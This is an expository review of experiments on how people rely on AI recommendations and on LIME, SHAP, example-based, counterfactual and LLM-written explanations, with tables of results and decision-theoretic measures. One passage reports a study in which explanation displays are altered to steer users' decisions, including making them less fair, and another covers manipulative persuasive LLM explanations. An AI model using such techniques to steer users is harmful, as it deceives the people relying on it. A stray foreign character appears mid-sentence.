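Reading for longer did not clearly improve people's judgement. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighted data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written description of the feature importances. The bar charts and written descriptions also made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. The table below gives the share of these disagreements in which they switched.

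| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants and formats | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no previous experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, previous experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, previous experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The texts persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people who saw bar charts gave up right answers slightly more readily than wrong ones. All formats were meant to convey the same kind of information, so a more elaborate presentation may make the AI seem more competent.

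The design doesn't quite support this conclusion. The groups that saw highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers chose the AI's recommendations in advance. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a second round, which used a trained model and SHAP values. The two systems may have made different mistakes, some more convincing than others. The estimates are also very imprecise. For inexperienced people, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22. Spillner and colleagues present their analysis as exploratory.

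### Reasons to override an AI

Even an attentive person needs a reason to reject a recommendation. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues looked for these reasons by asking 26 people to think aloud while they judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. Most participants were highly educated, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

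Each participant decided 16 cases alone and later saw the same cases with AI recommendations, of which ten were right and six were wrong. Half of the cases came with a LIME display, and the other half with two similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers.

The researchers identified three routes by which people came to override the AI:

- They had a strong intuition about the outcome. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some drivers are paid well.
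- They disagreed with how the explanation treated the features. Another participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, for instance because it had been wrong about both similar cases.

People who found no reason to reject the AI's advice usually deferred to it. One person studied a LIME display for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in it and felt "more comfortable relying on the AI prediction".

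The paper's counts for the two tasks combined give these accuracies:

| | AI wrong, deciding alone | AI wrong, with AI | AI right, deciding alone | AI right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 21% | 73% | 88% |
| Similar cases | 49% | 44% | 68% | 88% |

When the AI was right, people were equally accurate with LIME explanations and with similar cases, so the难difference in overall accuracy comes entirely from cases where the AI was wrong. In the income task, participants accepted 82% of wrong recommendations with LIME and 62% with similar cases. Overall accuracy with similar cases was about 71% in both tasks, higher than for people alone (60–61%) or the AI alone (62.5%). With LIME, it was 60.6% for incomes and 64.4% for biographies.

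Chen and colleagues conclude that the LIME displays increased overreliance while the similar cases did not. However, they compared both with people deciding alone, not with people who saw only a recommendation, so a recommendation without an explanation might have misled people just as much as one with LIME. The study is better evidence that similar cases lead to less overreliance than LIME does, although with 26 participants, the researchers treat the numbers as exploratory.

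#### How the displays changed people's minds

With LIME, participants who had been right on their own followed the AI to a wrong answer in 18 cases. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view of their own. In six they agreed with the explanation, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the AI anyway. The researchers think feature importance interferes with people's own intuition, particularly when the highlights are laid over the text. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading more.

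LIME explanations also occasionally led participants to reject correct advice. In 6 of 95 cases where both the participant and the AI had been right, the participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing LIME, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the weight of one feature. This never happened when participants were shown similar cases as the explanation.

These participants talked through every decision, so lack of effort can't fully explain their mistakes. They looked for reasons to doubt the AI and often didn't find any in the chart.

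The similar cases sometimes gave participants an obvious reason to reject the AI's recommendation. In 23 of 78 decisions on wrong recommendations, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants decided correctly in 20 of the 23. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), hardly more often than with LIME. Almost all of the advantage over LIME therefore came from participants seeing that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, which never happened when its recommendation was right. They could see this because the display included the correct answers to the similar cases, which LIME doesn't have.

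A subtler warning in the LIME displays was that the features for and against a prediction sometimes nearly cancelled out. Chen and colleagues counted a display as balanced if the difference fell below a set threshold. The AI was wrong in 41 of the 64 decisions with balanced displays, but in only 37 of the other 144. Few participants mentioned this pattern. Overall, participants caught 9 of the 41 mistakes with balanced displays and 7 of the 37 without, so the warning made practically no difference. A confidence score would probably convey much the same information in a single number.

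Participants were poor judges of which explanation helped them. Eleven preferred LIME and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven did better with similar cases. Some liked the highlights because they sped up reading.

The intuition account also predicts that people who know little about a task will depend most on signs of unreliability. The five participants with the lowest unaided scores did improve with similar cases, from 43.8% to 52.5%. But people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, so this is weak support for the prediction.

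### Faithful, faulty and altered explanations

People can use an explanation to judge a recommendation only if they understand what it shows. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this understanding depends on whether the explanation is correct. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on a small peak or valley that was hard to distinguish from the other bumps, and a heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the AI's answer. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones.

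The researchers shifted the heatmap by different amounts, so that its highlighted region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

| Overlap | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would have given 50%. The drop in scores from 100% to 85% overlap could be due to chance, but scores at 70% and 55% overlap were clearly lower than with a correct heatmap. No one in those two groups scored above 75%.

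Correct explanations did not ensure that people understood the AI either. In the group with perfect heatmaps, some people scored very well and others stayed close to guessing, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the AI used. Participants with faulty heatmaps were also poor judges of their own understanding. Ratings of the explanations were related to scores only in the group with perfect heatmaps, so a person with a faulty explanation may not notice that anything is wrong.

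Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI's output, not whether they accepted its mistakes. They chose meaningless curves so that nobody could use prior knowledge, whereas a fraud analyst can notice that a highlighted feature makes no sense. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't assume that making LIME or SHAP slightly more faithful to the model will help users understand it better.

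If people can't tell whether a display is faithful, someone could alter it to influence them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, collected decisions people had made with LIME, SHAP and modified displays, and trained a small neural network to predict how people would respond. They then searched for feature importances that would push people towards a chosen decision. They left the AI's recommendations unchanged and designed the altered displays to still support them. The tasks included recidivism prediction and toxic text detection.

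The altered displays influenced people's decisions. Displays designed to bias people against a particular group made decisions less fair, and participants mostly did not notice anything odd about the explanations. The same technique improved decisions in most of the tasks when the researchers used it to help.

These results don't fit a simple version of the competence account, in which only the presence of an explanation matters. People responded to what the bars and highlights showed, but couldn't tell whether the model had used the features that way. The technique requires no access to the model, so a company that designs only the screen could use it to influence decisions without changing any recommendations.

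## What an explanation can add in theory

LIME and SHAP displays give an ideal reasoner no evidence about the case, though participants in these experiments often treated the bars and highlights as evidence. A display can therefore help people only by making up for some way in which they fall short of the ideal.

### The argument from information

A formal proof in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the fact that software calculates an explanation from the features of the case and the model's prediction. The calculation doesn't use the outcome or any new fact about the case, so two payments with the same details and the same score get the same explanation.

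The proof then imagines a reasoner who sees the features and the prediction and knows how often each combination goes with each outcome. Suppose she knows that 45% of payments with this amount, this kind of address and this score are fraudulent. Such payments always come with bars of 0.30 and 0.20, so seeing the bars leaves her estimate at 45%. Her best decision doesn't change either, whatever the costs of a mistake. In symbols,

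$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y},$$

where $R$ is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees the items in the subscript: the features $X$, the prediction $\hat Y$ and the explanation $Z$.

This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. A "garbling" is a signal that someone could produce from another signal without knowing more about the truth, for instance by summarising it or adding noise. Under the theorem, a garbling is never more useful than the original signal for any decision. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof. The theorem also covers LIME's random deletions, because they are unrelated to whether the payment is fraudulent.

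### What real users lack

The theorem can't show that explanations are useless in practice, because no real user is in the ideal reasoner's position. An analyst doesn't have the model, can't take in 111 features and doesn't know how often each combination of them ends in fraud. By the same proof, an ideal reasoner who sees all the model's inputs gains nothing from the recommendation either, yet recommendations clearly helped people judge fake hotel reviews.

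Feature-importance explanations could help an analyst in a few ways. If the screen leaves out some of the model's inputs, an explanation that includes one of them gives her a new fact, although the screen could show her that input instead. If she doesn't know what a feature usually means, she can learn it from an explanation, as a reader might learn from highlights that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review. And if she has too little time to study everything, an explanation can direct her attention.

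Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that explanations can help people whose reasoning is limited, and they describe several kinds of limitation. One person perceives the features only imprecisely and may find the explanation easier to use than the full record. Another has sound beliefs but often fails to act on them. She could estimate whether the recommendation is right by checking whether the explanation highlights the features she would have used. A person who knows nothing about the task or the model's past performance can't make this check and would need direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

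Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method, causal diagrams. They also separate how the model decides from how the task should be decided. They argue that explanations can improve people's understanding of the model, but can't help them understand the task or spot errors unless we assume that they already know something about the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that help: whether a feature is relevant at all, and how it should affect the answer.

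Chen, Feng and colleagues found in experiments that participants agreed with the model more often when their intuitions about the task were removed, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers present these results as support for the theory, not as a direct test of it.

Their argument also assumes that the model contains no information that could improve its prediction, which is not always true. In the think-aloud study of incomes and biographies, the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where the LIME bars nearly cancelled out. Someone who knew this could have done better by rejecting every recommendation in those cases, without knowing anything about incomes or professions. The researchers had chosen a set of cases with many AI errors, so the pattern would probably be weaker in normal use.

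### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Even an ideal reasoner accepts some wrong recommendations, because sometimes nothing in the case reveals the error. An overreliance rate counts these unavoidable mistakes together with careless ones.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of doing worse than an ideal reasoner. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The framework looks at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's and uses four averages:

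- $R_\varnothing$, the better of always following the AI and always following the person;
- $R$, the result of an ideal reasoner who decides case by case which of the two to follow;
- $R^m$, the best result for someone who has to follow the AI as often as the real person does;
- $B$, the real person's result.

The two losses are then

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}.$$

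#### A small case

Suppose an analyst and a fraud model disagree about 100 payments. The model is right on 80% of the 60 ordinary payments and 20% of the 40 unusual ones. Within each group, the analyst can't tell from the screen which recommendations are right.

Always following the model gives 48 + 8 = 56 correct decisions, and always following the analyst gives 44. An ideal reasoner follows the model on ordinary payments and the analyst on unusual ones, which gives 48 + 32 = 80 correct decisions, 24 more than always following the model.

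When she sees only the recommendation, the analyst accepts 50 of the 60 ordinary recommendations and 20 of the 40 unusual ones, and makes 62 right decisions. If she had still accepted 70 but chosen them perfectly, she would have accepted all 60 ordinary ones and 10 unusual ones, and made 74 right decisions. Her reliance loss is (80 − 74)/24, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is (74 − 62)/24, or 50%. The table adds two imaginary explanations.

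| | Accepted, ordinary | Accepted, unusual | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 80 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Recommendation only | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 62 | 25% | 50% | 59% |
| Persuasive explanation | 55 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 56 | 75% | 25% | 89% |
| Informative explanation | 55 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 68 | 25% | 25% | 52% |

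With the informative explanation, the analyst still accepts 70 recommendations, but more of them concern ordinary payments, which halves the discrimination loss. With the persuasive explanation, she accepts almost every recommendation and makes no more correct decisions than if she had always followed the model.

The discrimination loss is misleading on its own. It is also 25% with the persuasive explanation, even though the analyst has become much worse at telling the two kinds of payment apart. Someone who accepts nearly every recommendation can make few mistakes in choosing which to reject, and at 100% acceptance the loss is zero by definition. Researchers therefore need to report both losses together.

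Like Schoeffer and colleagues, the 2024 framework uses "over-reliance" to mean following the AI too often overall, but its benchmark is an ideal reasoner rather than the AI's accuracy.

#### Applied to earlier experiments

In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little by combining their judgments with the model's. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Participants who were told the model's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is odd because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it gave no information about which recommendations to reject. Perhaps it led people to override the model only when they felt sure.

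The same analysis covers the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where the explanations were sentences. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. On this evidence, making people generally more sceptical of the AI would not have helped much. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest telling people when the AI tends to be right, instead of describing only how it decides, as LIME and SHAP do.

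A third reanalysis covers a rearrest prediction experiment that included no explanations. It suggests that asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's reduces reliance loss but slightly increases discrimination loss.

The sizes of these losses depend on how researchers estimate the ideal result. Because every text is unique, the ideal reasoner in a naive calculation can memorise the right answer to each one, and every mistake that looks avoidable counts as a failure to discriminate. The researchers used this generous benchmark in their main analysis, but report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases.

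### Three values of an explanation

The 2024 framework measures how well people use recommendations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values to measure how much an explanation could contribute and how much it actually does.

The **theoretical value** is the gap in performance between an ideal reasoner who sees all the features and one who knows only how common each outcome is. It is an upper limit for any explanation and depends only on the task. The **human-complementary value** is the part of the theoretical value that people's decisions without the explanation don't already capture. The researchers estimate it by comparing the ideal reasoner who sees the features with one who sees only those human decisions. The **behavioural value** is the change in people's results when they receive the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment.

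Suppose half of the payments in a test are fraudulent, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. An ideal reasoner could reach 80% from the payment details, and analysts without explanations reach 65%. The theoretical value is then 30 percentage points and the human-complementary value is 15. If explanations raise the analysts' accuracy to 67%, their behavioural value is only two points, 13 short of the potential gain. If the ideal reasoner could reach only 66%, explanations could have added at most one point, and the experiment would hardly have been worth running.

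The researchers also estimate how much information an explanation gives about the outcome without the features. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, similar cases gave more information than LIME or SHAP, but none of the explanations added much to what the human decisions already contained. Those decisions came from rules applied to radiologists' reports, so this result is weak evidence of how real doctors would use the explanations.

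#### Fake reviews and sentiment

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to the hotel reviews used by Lai and Tan and the beer and book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues. The table shows the behavioural values in percentage points of accuracy.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews, similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
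| Hotel reviews, random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, words for the recommendation | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews, words for both sides | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Book reviews, adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews, hand-picked phrases | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews, words for the recommendation | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews, words for both sides | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Beer reviews, adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
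| Beer reviews, hand-picked phrases | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The researchers attribute the contrast to how well people did without explanations. Their unaided decisions about hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for help. Decisions about beer and book reviews already captured most of what the explanations could reveal. According to the paper, applying the framework to a pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict the disappointing sentiment results before anyone ran the study.

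The random highlights fit this account less well, because they produced about two thirds of the gain from real highlights. Most of the gain from random highlights can be explained by people accepting the model's advice more often. Lai and Tan's figures imply that random highlights raised agreement with the model by at least seven percentage points. With a model that is right 87% of the time, blindly accepting that many more recommendations would raise accuracy by more than five points. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped people judge the reviews or reject wrong recommendations.

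The estimates of what the explanations could reveal are also less certain because the hotel data didn't include the highlights that participants had seen, so the researchers recreated them from the original instructions. This doesn't affect the changes in accuracy in the table.

#### Must an explanation allow checking?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify a recommendation. Knowing a model's overall accuracy doesn't let a doctor verify its recommendation for a particular patient, but if the accuracy is low, it can lead her to rely more on her own observations and so make a better decision.

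This objection to the general claim is fair, but it is weaker for LIME and SHAP because their bars don't show how reliable the model is. The bars could help in the same indirect way only if they prompted people to use their own knowledge at the right moments, and the think-aloud study found that this seldom happened.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tried to design an explanation that highlights information people miss. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, uses past human decisions and outcomes to estimate how much useful information a prediction adds to the human decision. It then shows how each feature affects that amount, rather than the prediction itself as ordinary SHAP does. An online experiment measured how much people's errors fell compared with deciding alone. The reduction was larger for people who saw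 ILIV-SHAP together with ordinary SHAP than for people who saw only SHAP or no explanation. An ideal reasoner would still learn nothing from ILIV-SHAP, but it draws on records of human decisions and outcomes that ordinary users don't have.

### When participants can't know the best answer

To say that people relied on an AI too much, researchers need a standard for how much they should have relied on it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments give participants too little information for that standard to exist. Participants need to know which answers they can give, how the researchers will score those answers, and enough about how cases, recommendations and outcomes are related for an ideal reasoner to work out the best answer.

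One review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Seven of the 39 clearly used the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate them.

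Among the studies covered earlier, Hullman and colleagues rated Bansal and colleagues' experiment well defined and Lai and Tan's partly well defined. Carton, Mei and Resnick's toxicity study and Wang and Yin's experiment did not meet the standard. Even Bansal and colleagues paid participants by one rule and evaluated them by another. Their bonus for accuracy above 90% gave participants a reason to gamble on overriding the model.

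An imaginary study in the paper shows how the problem affects claims about overreliance. Participants decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. They know that the model is right 80% of the time and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but they don't know how often flights are delayed. Participants who also see LIME explanations follow more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

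Participants can't know exactly what the confidence figure means. A confidence of 70% might be an average of 95% for predictions that a flight will be on time and 45% for predictions of a delay. An ideal reasoner would then follow the on-time predictions and reject the delay predictions, but participants can't learn this from the instructions. Hullman and colleagues also object that the figure depends on the flight's features and not on the prediction. That makes no difference if the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, but their complaint about the vague wording is still valid.

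#### Which conclusions this weakens

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups remain valid despite the criticism. If people shown highlights accept more wrong recommendations than people who aren't, the highlights caused the increase in that experiment. Hullman and colleagues agree that such causal conclusions remain possible. But researchers can't conclude that participants were biased or careless, or that they should have known better.

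Researchers can use "overreliance" to describe accepting a wrong recommendation, but treating the overreliance rate as a measure of poor judgement is a problem. In Lai and Tan's recommendation-only group, participants did not know that the model was right 87% of the time, so nobody can say how often they should have followed it.

How much an explanation influences people may also depend on whether they know how accurate the AI is. People who don't know may take a polished explanation as a sign of accuracy, and it might influence them less if they knew the AI's record. A company whose analysts see monthly error statistics should therefore be careful about applying results from participants who saw none.

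One reply to the criticism is that real decision-makers seldom get a complete description of their problem either. A fraud analyst brings years of experience, and her manager may only want to know whether a new display makes her miss more fraud. Researchers can test that with a randomised comparison in her normal work, without reference to an ideal reasoner. To explain why she misses more fraud, they also need to know what she could have concluded from the information she had.

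#### What experimenters can do

The simplest remedy is to tell participants how common each outcome is and how often each kind of recommendation is right, or to show them a representative set of past cases with their outcomes. This information must match the cases used in the test. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often state a model's general accuracy and then show participants cases on which it does better or worse. Experimenters who deliberately include extra AI errors are especially likely to create this mismatch.

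Researchers should also tell participants how answers will be scored, and use the same rule in the analysis. Alternatively, they can ask for probabilities and pay participants by a rule that rewards honest estimates, as Green and Chen did. To account for what participants already know, researchers can ask them for their own answers first and include those answers when calculating the best possible result.

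Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant before the experiment and comparing real participants' results with the simulated ones afterwards. Extra questions can help show why real participants do worse than the ideal one. They may start with wrong ideas about how common an outcome is, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it or choose badly given what they believe. If Green and Chen's participants mainly misjudged how common violations were, for example, telling them the overall rate might have helped.

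## Feature importance compared with other decision support

A LIME or SHAP display gives an ideal reasoner no new information about a case, but other kinds of support can, such as the outcomes of similar cases or a document relevant to a claim. Designers can also change when people see the AI recommendation, or withhold it and show only an analysis. In experiments from 2021 to 2026, some of the alternatives tested reduced overreliance, although often only compared with an ordinary feature-importance display. Explanations written by language models mostly had the same effects as highlighted words and bar charts, except in one experiment with logic questions.

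### Similar pictures instead of a heatmap

Casolin, Salim and Newell compared feature-based and example-based explanations in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Their 274 participants named the species of bird in 12 photographs, using reference pictures, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw a SHAP heatmap of the pixels that influenced that answer, a third saw the two most similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw those photographs with heatmaps on them.

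| What participants saw | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 41.1% | 11.2% | 7.2 points |
| SHAP heatmap | 33.1% | 16.3% | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 20.7% | 7.3 points |
| Similar photographs with heatmaps | 50.4% | 27.3% | 5.5 points |

The two groups with similar photographs, taken together, gave up significantly more right answers than the recommendation-only group. They also corrected significantly more wrong answers than the heatmap group. People with heatmaps did slightly worse on both measures than people with no explanation, but these differences could be due to chance.

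In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, by contrast, similar cases led to less overreliance than LIME, mostly because participants could see which of those cases the AI had got wrong. Casolin and colleagues left out the correct labels and the AI's predictions so that the photographs would contain no more information than the heatmaps. Similar photographs without labels can easily mislead, because if the AI mistakes a bird for a similar-looking species, the software tends to retrieve photographs of that species, and the resemblance seems to confirm the mistake.

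In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both pictures showed the species it had named, participants shown pictures guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than those shown heatmaps. But such pictures had not helped people reject wrong answers in the first task.

The analysis was exploratory, and each participant saw only five wrong recommendations. The researchers also entered 50% for participants whose ratios they couldn't calculate, which pulls the averages towards that value.

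### Counterfactuals for loan applications

Cau and Spano tested more formats in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). They divided 288 people into six groups, who all accepted or rejected the same eight loan applications after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI. Another saw a random forest's recommendation, its confidence and its accuracy on test data. The other four groups also saw an explanation:

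- a SHAP chart;
- three similar applications with the model's predictions for them;
- an if-then rule (an anchor);
- three counterfactual versions of the application.

In Cau and Spano's planned test, counterfactuals and feature-based explanations (SHAP) had almost the same estimated effect on accuracy (log-odds of 0.39 and 0.34). Neither effect met the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01 ($p$ = 0.015 and 0.035). These results don't support the claim in their summary that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature-based explanations did not.

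The case for counterfactuals rests on a follow-up analysis that allowed their effect to differ between correct and incorrect recommendations. Under the usual interpretation, its coefficients mean that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. That would be what designers want, but Cau and Spano describe the benefit as greater reliance on correct recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one kind of counterfactual helped people when a defendant's risk score was wrong.

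However, the AI model was wrong about only three of the eight applications, so the result could be due to something unusual about one or two of them. The paper also uses the group without AI as its baseline. If the statistical model does too, these figures compare people who saw both a recommendation and counterfactuals with people who had no help, and don't isolate the effect of the counterfactuals. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

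The model's stated confidence clearly influenced people, whose odds of agreeing with a recommendation were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high as when it was low. In these test cases, high-confidence predictions were right two times out of four, compared with three times out of four for low-confidence predictions.

### Greying out irrelevant words

When people explain something, they usually leave out what the listener would consider irrelevant. Lai, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to LIME in *Selective Explanations* (2023). LIME sometimes marks irrelevant words, such as "this" and "to", as signs of a negative film review. Participants first indicated which words mattered in ten reviews. A small model then predicted which words they would consider relevant in new reviews, and the display greyed out the other highlights.

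In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, half of which the AI had classified wrongly. Selecting highlights based on human input made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance compared with ordinary LIME highlights, although people found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. The input may have been poor. Participants who wrote down relevant words themselves listed only 11 on average, and none of the ten most common words indicated a bad review. Those who instead approved or rejected LIME's words approved 52. Most mistakes also concerned just two reviews, so the choice of reviews strongly influenced the result.

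The paper's evidence of lower overreliance comes from a second experiment with 161 people, which used the majority opinion of earlier participants to decide which words to grey out. Greying out irrelevant words could plausibly reduce overreliance because, in the first experiment, it increased the share of the remaining highlights that supported the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Other people's opinions also add information about the task rather than the model, which an ordinary LIME display lacks.

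Lai and colleagues compared selective highlights only with unselected ones, so selection may simply undo some of the harm that ordinary highlights do.

### An AI that analyses instead of recommending

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three forms of AI support based on LIME. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with AI support. The "recommender" named a category and highlighted words for and against it. The "analyser" highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two most likely, without choosing between them. The "devil's advocate" showed only words that counted against the participant's own answer, even if the model agreed with that answer.

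Each form came in two versions, one with a model that was correct on about 90% of the items and one with a model that was correct on about 65%. People working alone were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers told everyone how accurate their model was.

Participants made significantly fewer errors on items the weaker model misclassified when it acted as an analyser or devil's advocate than when it made recommendations. With the stronger model, recommendations led to the highest accuracy. Participants who had the analyser or devil's advocate made more errors on items the model had classified correctly.

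One would expect this if the analyser and the devil's advocate only weakened the model's influence, which helps only if the model is less accurate than the person. Even with the weaker model, people's final decisions were not significantly more accurate with the analyser than with the recommender. An organisation that knows its model is less accurate than its staff might do better to stop using the model.

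When the model got an item wrong, Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as overreliance, including mistakes people would have made anyway. The stronger model made only two errors, so estimates of overreliance on it are rough. Every group also saw the words LIME identified as important, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted fewer wrong recommendations without them.

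### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a way of making people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. The interface may require their own decision first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. These measures change how people get to see the explanation but not its content.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment. As Cau and Spano describe it, participants had to swap ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI and explanations. The researchers compared forcing designs with ordinary explanations, and also looked at "need for cognition", the trait of enjoying mental effort. People high in this trait generally did better at the task, but they trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations. People low in the trait found the task more demanding and the system more complex. Designs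 that require effort may therefore widen the gap between these two groups.

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. It may also make people accept correct advice less often, as happened when the veterinary radiologists answered before seeing the AI's advice. A forcing design is an improvement only if it reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations more than acceptance of right ones, or if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

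Making people answer first or wait doesn't guarantee that they will use an explanation well either. Casolin and colleagues had everyone answer first, and participants who were shown similar photographs still abandoned more correct answers than those who weren't. In the used-car experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, everyone had to look at each advertisement for at least 20 seconds, yet explanations did not help them reject wrong advice. Neither experiment had a group without the forced step, so they don't show what effect the step had.

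Cau and Spano also compared people high and low in need for cognition, but gave them ordinary explanations of loan decisions without cognitive forcing. The two groups were about equally accurate ($p=0.78$) and found the task about equally difficult. This fits the idea that the trait matters mainly when an interface demands effort, but the loan task may have been too hard for the trait to make a difference.

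### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of features into fluent prose, or write reasons for a recommendation without access to the model that made it. The second approach is convenient for a company that buys its classifier from someone else. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested this second approach in *From Text to Trust* (2025), using recommendations from random forests that were right 76% of the time when predicting income and 62% when predicting recidivism.

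GPT-4 received each profile and the recommendation, and wrote a short analysis of how every feature might have contributed to it. For a defendant facing a felony charge, for instance, it wrote that such charges are associated with more severe criminal behaviour. The researchers treat these texts as justifications because GPT-4 had no information about how the random forest worked. They instructed GPT-4 to give reasons supporting the prediction, whether it was right or wrong, whereas a SHAP chart also shows which features counted against a prediction.

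The analyses did not significantly improve accuracy when participants saw them all at once. Showing them one at a time did not significantly improve it either, even though participants then had to go through at least one to three analyses before deciding and could mark whether they agreed with each.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on how people had reacted to the analyses and used it to choose which ones to show next. In a second experiment, people who saw this selection were significantly more accurate, relied less on wrong recommendations and saw fewer analyses than people who saw analyses presented in other ways. Like Li and Yin's technique for altering charts, the method could be misused.

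#### More persuasive, but no more accurate

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Their 320 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether pupils would pass a class. GPT-4o made recommendations, which were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, and wrote neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage participants from skipping them. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

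The explanations did not significantly change accuracy ($p=0.44$). People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral version. The extremely persuasive versions, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, increased reliance less, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. People distinguished right from wrong recommendations fairly well when they saw only the recommendation, and less well when they also saw an explanation. About 30% of participants who saw the recommendation alone or with neutral text outperformed the AI, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive text, but this difference was not significant. Marusich and colleagues also generated new explanations with more recent models. These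 were similar enough that they expected much the same results, but they did not test them on people.

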